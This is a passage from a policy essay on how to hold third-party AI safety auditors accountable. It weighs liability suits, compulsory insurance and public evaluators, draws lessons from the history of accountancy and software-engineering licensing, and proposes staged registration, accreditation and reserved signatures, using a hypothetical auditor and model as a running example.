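Those families made no contract with anyone. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) notes that companies can divide liability among themselves by contract but cannot do so efficiently for harm to outsiders. A court would also need to decide what a careful evaluator would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts could judge this by voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, even where no law requires anyone to follow them. That framework has no pass mark, so it might help the families less than they hoped.

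In Illinois, a licence could make an auditor harder to sue. The state's accountancy law protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, unless the accountant knew that a primary purpose of the work was to benefit or influence the person suing. A CPA firm that signed an AI audit might claim this protection, but an unlicensed lab could not. If the state wants licences to protect the public, it should settle whether AI audits fall within that law.

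Even a successful lawsuit might recover very little. Suppose Priya's lab has $25 million, including its insurance, and Lark 4 causes $1 billion of damage. Extra tests costing $200,000 would have cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That would have reduced the expected damage by $1 million but the lab's expected bill by only $25,000, so a lab that cared only about lawsuits would skip the tests.

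### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would address both the client's choice and the shortage of money by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged Lark 4 to be safe would have to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a hired verifier would lose at most its fee and its business. Larkfield could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money.

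Insurers may also have more reason than their customers to prevent harm. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant but ignores the benefit to the neighbours, which a company that insures the whole street would take into account. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for research into safeguards that all of them could use.

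The insurer needs to be able to set a price. According to the Institute for Law and AI, early cyber insurers struggled because companies hid most attacks, and the insurers mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Laws that make AI developers report safety incidents should help insurers price common harms, but they can't supply a history of catastrophes. If disasters are rare enough, an insurer could charge too little for years, pay its shareholders and fail when the first large claim arrives. A regulator would have to make it hold enough capital to cover such a claim.

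An insurer also pays only up to its policy limit, and only when the law holds its customer liable. If the families in the Lark 4 case couldn't prove causation against Larkfield, the insurer would have little reason to demand better tests. Nuclear power shows how much compulsory insurance can cover. American operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each large site and share further losses among themselves, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress capped their liability at that total.

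Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophic losses, and would bar them from meeting the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a law but did not fund the article. Google has arranged for the insurers Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer cover expressly for AI through its cloud service, but such arrangements are still the exception, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

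Insurers would still need evaluators. Freedman and Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that independent verification would have to come first, because it would let an insurance market emerge. An insurer would probably hire people like Priya to evaluate Lark 4 before covering it. The main change is that she would work for a company that loses money if she misses something, which seems a real improvement on working for Larkfield.

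### Public evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends against letting private bodies carry out the most sensitive evaluations. It compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear power and listed companies' accounts. Public bodies did more of the work where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the auditor had to see sensitive information. In cybersecurity at nuclear plants, for example, public bodies help collect the evidence, judge it and oversee the auditors.

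Frontier AI has most of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could do security audits, governance audits and tests that need only ordinary access, under public supervision. This division suits Larkfield. An accounting firm could check who has access to Lark 4's weights, while government scientists could use information that no private lab should hold to test whether the model could help someone make a toxin.

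The study shows who does the work in other industries but, as its authors acknowledge, doesn't measure whether public auditors do it better. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Stein and colleagues put the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000, and developers can offer strong AI researchers several times that. A government could probably recruit a few dozen excellent people who cared about the work, but recruiting hundreds would be much harder, so it would have to limit its audits to the most dangerous AI abilities.

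Access would be easier to fix, because a government can compel developers to grant it. Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee it. Without that guarantee, a public institute depends on the developer's goodwill, much as Priya does.

A public evaluator would be independent of Larkfield but not of politicians. The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it, but Canadian Accountant later reported that it had lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. A government that wanted a national champion in AI could put similar pressure on its evaluators. Victims would also find it harder to sue a public body, since federal law bars most claims over the government's misstatements and policy judgements. Public evaluators should therefore publish their methods and as many results as security allows, so that outsiders can notice if standards slip.

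### What losing a licence would deter

A CPA who loses their licence can no longer sign audits, and often loses a career built over decades. A licensed AI auditor might lose much less. If the licence covered only the annual audit report, an auditor who lost it could still test models, publish papers or take a better-paid job at a developer. The threat of losing a licence would matter more to an organisation whose income came from signing those reports.

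Regulators may also hesitate to carry out a threat to close an auditor. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. If only three labs could audit frontier developers, closing one might leave Larkfield with no independent auditor for the year, and everyone would know it. A board would need smaller penalties it could use without hesitation, such as barring a lab from taking new clients or making another lab repeat part of its next audit.

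Revoking a licence or suing an auditor would do little about a disaster that had already happened, but an inspector can act earlier. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could visit Priya's lab without notice, choose a report and ask for the test records. If she had reported 300 runs but done only 30, she could lose her licence before Lark 4 had hurt anyone.

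## Whether a licence can come before a settled practice

An inspector who finds that Priya Raman reported 300 runs but did only 30 can prove misconduct without an expert. But suppose Priya did all 300, found nothing wrong with Lark 4 and missed a fault that another lab found a month later. To discipline her, a licensing board would need to know what a competent evaluator would have done, and evaluators in much of the field don't yet agree on that. Opponents of California's AI auditing bills wanted the state to wait until evaluators agreed. Supporters thought agreement would come sooner if auditors had official work to do.

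### The case for waiting

Applied to a licence, the case for waiting has five steps:

1. A licence tells the public that its holder has mastered a body of knowledge.
2. People who evaluate AI models don't yet share one.
3. Examiners would therefore have to test something else, such as general auditing or last year's techniques.
4. That examination would turn away some capable evaluators and pass some weak ones.
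5. The public would trust the licence anyway, and could end up worse off than with no licence.

Industry groups pressed this argument against AB 1405 in 2025, although the bill proposed only a register. In a letter to the state senate, the Business Software Alliance (2025) called AI auditing "immature" and said it lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to do the work. The alliance also doubted that the field would be ready by 2027, when the register was due to open. Legislators later moved the opening to 2029. The alliance's doubt was reasonable, since Krywko could still find no standard for a rigorous frontier audit in September 2026.

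The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the bill premature. They warned of "costly, inconsistent, and potentially ineffective audits" that would damage trust in AI and in auditing, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025). They wanted the state to encourage voluntary assessments first, by outsiders or by the companies themselves. The Chamber's witness told a hearing in July 2025 that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

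Neither group said that a licence would shut out capable people. The Chamber's coalition complained that AB 1405 asked too little of auditors. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), it said auditors should be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" who hold certificates proving their expertise and face legal consequences for negligence. That is close to a description of a CPA. The coalition seems to have objected more to the order of events than to a profession of AI auditors.

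The Chamber weakened its case for waiting for standards in 2026, when it opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. The bill then proposed a seven-member commission to write the missing standards. The Chamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. This is a fair criticism of the commission, which legislators eventually dropped. But if a state must wait for bodies that take many years to write standards, it will have none when the first compulsory audits begin.

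The Business Software Alliance proposed that companies instead run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. Frontier developers already do something similar when they publish safety frameworks and risk reports. Larkfield's own assessment of Lark 4 would give an auditor something to examine, but the public couldn't tell from it whether Larkfield had been honest. The alliance's members include OpenAI, which might have to pay for audits, and EY, which might sell them. OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law the following year, so at least one member no longer thought compulsory audits should wait.

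### The case for acting now

Auditors will begin signing the Illinois audit reports in 2028, whether or not evaluators have agreed on their methods by then, and the public will read the summaries. If the state waits for a settled practice before it supervises auditors, unsupervised auditors will write the first reports.

Supporters of early action add that professions develop their standards after someone gives them responsibility. At the July 2025 hearing, Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on, and called AB 1405 "a good first step". TechEquity Action told the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that AI auditing "needs structure and standards to grow". Both were defending a register, and neither asked for an examination or a rule that only licensed auditors may sign opinions.

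Malackowski and Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, cite historical examples in their column on the Illinois law. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had defined grades of grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. The Malackowskis also credit the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around company accounts. They expect AI to follow the same course, with independence rules, peer review and accreditation.

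These examples support the case for waiting almost as well. In the column's account, someone first devises a way to measure the new thing, and a profession then forms around the measurement. The Board of Trade could train inspectors because it had already decided what counted as good wheat. Nobody has devised an equivalent grade for catastrophic risk. Underwriters Laboratories tests products as an organisation, so it is a better precedent for accrediting evaluation labs than for licensing individuals.

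A more recent test is New York City's 2021 law requiring employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited that law as the main reason many AI auditing firms, including Holistic AI and Babl, already existed. So a legal duty can quickly create a supply of auditors. But the city also told them what to calculate. They divide the selection rate for each group of applicants by the rate for the most-selected group, which takes little more than arithmetic once the data are available. Even then, when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found only 18 that had posted an audit. Some of the others may have had no duty to post one, because the law let employers decide whether their tools were covered.

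In 2024, before it supported compulsory testing, Anthropic made the best case for acting early. It admitted that nobody knew which standards AI systems should meet, and wrote that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime". On this view, early audits are partly experiments, and the state should keep records that others can learn from. This is a strong reason to start auditing but a weaker one to license auditors, because licensing fixes who may take part before anyone has seen the results.

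### How accountants got their standards

American accountants had a protected title long before they agreed on auditing standards. New York's law of 1896 reserved the name "certified public accountant" for people who held a state certificate, but anyone could still audit a company. By the mid-1920s every state had a CPA law.

The early examiners had existing knowledge to test. Merchants had used double-entry bookkeeping for four centuries, and New York's first candidates answered questions on the theory of accounts, practical accounting, auditing and commercial law. The profession had no binding rule, however, about how much checking an auditor must do before signing. The Federal Reserve began publishing advice on this in 1917, but auditors did not have to follow it.

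The weakness became obvious in December 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented much of its business. Its president, a convicted swindler named Philip Musica who called himself F. Donald Coster, had worked with his brothers to forge the paperwork for a trade in crude drugs supposedly stored in Canada. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets didn't exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the documents but hadn't visited the warehouses or written to the customers who supposedly owed money. Most auditors at the time didn't routinely do either.

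In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of the AICPA, made it normal procedure for auditors to observe a client's stock being counted and to confirm with customers what they owed. From 1941 the SEC required auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The institute's members didn't approve a general list of standards until 1948, so for seven years auditors stated that they had followed standards that nobody had fully written down. Auditors in Illinois may be in the same position in 2028, because the state's AI law uses the same phrase.

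States limited public accountancy to licensed accountants at different times, and courts resisted at first. Oklahoma's supreme court struck down a ban on uncertified accountants in *State v. Riedell* (1924), partly because it thought the ban tended to create a monopoly. The Illinois court rejected a similar restriction in *Frazer v. Shelton* (1926). Maryland adopted one of the first lasting restrictions in 1924, and other states followed over several decades, commonly letting uncertified accountants already in practice continue. New York didn't restrict the practice until 1959, 63 years after it protected the CPA title and 11 years after the profession approved its standards.

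This history shows that a state can usefully create a credential before a practice has settled. New York's title helped the public recognise people who understood accounts, and it left everyone else free to work. It also gave the profession a membership that could adopt rules when a crisis came. Maryland even reserved the work for licence holders at an early stage.

But the history gives little reason to expect that a licence will produce standards. Certified accountants worked for 42 years without requiring one another to inspect a client's warehouses. They changed after a large fraud at McKesson & Robbins, under pressure from a federal regulator that Congress had created only four years earlier. Investors in the company lost money because of the delay, but an equally long delay in AI could lead to deaths, and a single catastrophe might do far more damage than any fraud. A state that creates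 a credential early therefore also needs a way to force standards to improve before a disaster happens.

### The software engineering licence

Software engineers faced the same question more recently. In 1998 the Texas engineering board decided to license them. No examination in the subject existed, so the board could license experienced applicants without one.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers. In 1999 its council called licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The ACM had been working with the IEEE Computer Society on a guide to what every software engineer should know. It withdrew from their joint committee in 2000 because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

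John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in safety-critical software who advised the ACM, gave more detailed reasons. Engineers normally take a general examination before the one in their own field, and the general paper then covered subjects such as thermodynamics and the strength of materials, which many excellent programmers had never studied and didn't need. Knight and Leveson also feared that the public would take a licence as proof that someone could build safe software, which no examination could establish. These two objections correspond to the steps about testing the wrong things and lending false confidence. A state that made Priya qualify through the CPA examination would repeat the first mistake, because it would test her on tax.

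The national council of engineering boards first offered a professional examination in software engineering in April 2013. When the council announced that it would drop the examination after April 2019, it reported that only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, though the United States had more than a million software developers.

Few engineers took the exam, mainly because they had little to gain from a licence. Most worked for companies whose employees didn't need one, and hardly any law required a licensed engineer to sign off a program. The low turnout doesn't show that the ACM was right to call the subject too unsettled to examine, because the IEEE Computer Society had published its guide to the body of knowledge in 2004 and the examiners were able to write an exam. With so few licence holders, nobody could tell whether they wrote safer software.

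AI auditing will differ in one respect, because Illinois requires a signed report. Reserving that signature for licensed auditors would give people, though perhaps only a few dozen, a reason to take the examination. The software council dropped an examination that drew about 16 candidates per sitting, and an AI examination might draw no more.

In the meantime, regulators found other ways to check dangerous software. Since the early 1980s, aircraft makers have used agreed guidance on the evidence they must produce about an airliner's software, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must be satisfied before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA also appoints individual engineers to approve some of this evidence on its behalf. It appoints each engineer for a defined type of work and can end the appointment. This provides a named and accountable signatory without licensing a whole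 profession. But many of these engineers work for the manufacturer, an arrangement that an AI regulator should not copy.

### Negligence without a custom

A licence could also change how courts judge a careless evaluator. In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done, and common practice is only evidence of that. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a 1928 storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand explained that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

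Courts have traditionally treated professionals differently, judging them by the customs of their profession. A doctor who did what competent doctors customarily do has usually met the standard of care, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Accountants get similar treatment. The judge in *Escott v. BarChris* said he would not hold accountants to a higher standard than their profession recognised.

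This protection makes sense if the custom rests on long experience. If AI evaluators had a licence but no settled customs, the protection could fail in two ways. Suppose the families of people killed with Lark 4's help sue Priya. Her expert testifies that 300 runs were plenty, and theirs testifies that no serious lab would have stopped before 3,000. The jury would have no established practice to compare the two opinions with. Or three labs might do nearly all the audits and all stop at 300. Their habit could then become the legal standard, and Priya could defend herself by showing that her competitors were just as careless. Price Waterhouse could have made much the same defence about the Canadian warehouses in 1938.

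A court might not treat an unlicensed evaluator such as Priya as a professional. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal court in New Jersey refused to let a client sue computer consultants for professional malpractice. It reasoned that professional codes and state licensing justify the special trust that clients place in professionals. A court that followed this reasoning would apply ordinary negligence rules to an unlicensed evaluator, and could find the whole field careless. A premature licence might therefore reduce some evaluators' liability.

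A few courts have overruled a professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington supreme court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although doctors didn't routinely test people under 40. But most other courts didn't follow that decision, and victims of an AI catastrophe shouldn't have to depend on a court following it.

A better remedy would be for legislators to pass a statute that sets a few minimum steps, such as checking that a test system is offline, and provides that following common practice is no defence to skipping them. The statute could also let courts hold auditors to their own written plans. In *BarChris* the accountant had skipped some of the steps in his firm's written programme, which made his carelessness much easier to prove. AI auditors will have to file their standard operating procedures with California's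 register, though licensed accountants may be exempt. If Priya promised 3,000 runs in her procedure and did 300, a court could compare the two numbers without asking what other labs do. She might respond by promising less, so the agency would need to watch for procedures that became vaguer every year.

### Registration, accreditation and then a reserved signature

A state could introduce licensing in stages. It could first register everyone who signs a compulsory audit, then accredit organisations for particular kinds of work, and finally allow only licensed auditors to sign. It would need to set the conditions for taking each step in advance.

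| Step | What the state would require | What should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Auditors file their names, methods, access and results | The first compulsory audit |
| Accreditation | Organisations pass blind exercises in a named kind of work | Competent teams reach the same correct answers in trials |
| Reserved signature | Only people in accredited organisations sign one specified report | Accredited auditors make fewer mistakes, and there are enough of them |

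California has begun on the first two steps. State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan rewrote SB 813 and AB 1405 to work together, with one bill providing standards and the other a register, according to a press release from McNerney's office. Neither enacted law provides for a reserved signature later. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an early supporter, described AB 1405's rules as a "starting point for safeguards to evolve from", but someone still has to decide when to take the next step.

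Registration should start with the first audits in 2028, a year before California's register opens. Illinois could do this with little extra work because its audit reports must already name the people involved and describe their methods. An official could publish a list of those people from the reports and add any serious mistakes found later. If an auditor missed a copied set of model weights in 2028, the next developer considering that auditor would know about it.

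Even a register has risks, as its opponents warned. A customer could easily mistake the registration number in an auditor's advertisement for a mark of quality. The agency will state on its website that it doesn't endorse anyone, but fewer people will see the notice there, so the advertisement should carry it too.

Cost could also keep people out. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported an estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a small non-profit. The final scheme may cost less. The law also caps fees and doesn't require them to cover the full cost, so legislators could, and probably should, pay for much of it from taxes.

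Accreditation should begin once there is evidence that competent teams get the same answers. Suppose a regulator gives two labs the same 40 claims to check, such as that only people on a given list had access to a model's weights, and the labs agree on 38, or 95%. Some of that agreement may be luck. If each lab approved 90% of claims at random, they would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond luck by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. If the regulator had made half the claims false and each lab had approved half of them, luck would produce only 50% agreement, and the same 38 matches would give a kappa of 0.90.

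Forty claims are also a small sample, so the labs' true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 83%. After three years with the same results, the lower limit would rise to about 89%, if the work hadn't changed much. That assumption is reasonable for access logs but poor for tests of whether a model would deceive its overseers. Accreditation would therefore come at different times for different kinds of work, and for some it might never come.

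Agreement between auditors doesn't show that they are right. In 1938 two firms could have audited McKesson & Robbins separately without checking the warehouses and agreed that everything was fine. The regulator must know the right answers, so it has to prepare records with planted errors or models with planted faults. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the state run voluntary pilot programmes to find out whether its standards worked, and those programmes would have been a good place for such exercises.

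Reserving the signature should come last because it does the most harm if the state has chosen the wrong people. Before that, the regulator should have other teams repeat a random sample of audits, including some signed by unaccredited auditors. If both groups made equally serious mistakes, reserving the signature would only reduce the supply of auditors. There must also be enough accredited organisations that developers can still find an auditor if the regulator suspends one. The reservation should cover one kind of report at a time, starting with compliance audits, and it should lapse if a new type of model makes the old exercises useless.

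Triggers can also be abused. Developers that disliked audits could keep demanding more evidence, and accredited labs could press for an early reservation to get rid of competitors. The people who decide whether the state has reached a trigger shouldn't earn their living from either group. The statute should also set a date, perhaps in 2031, by which they must either take the next step or publish their reasons for waiting. The Chamber's proposal for voluntary assessments first had no such date, so the wait could have been indefinite.

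A scandal could force legislators to act sooner than any timetable planned. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy. If an auditor approved Larkfield's safeguards a month before a disaster, legislators would want a licence within weeks and would probably copy the accountants' licence because it is the closest one available. A state that had already drafted the later steps and run a few years of blind exercises would have something better to enact.
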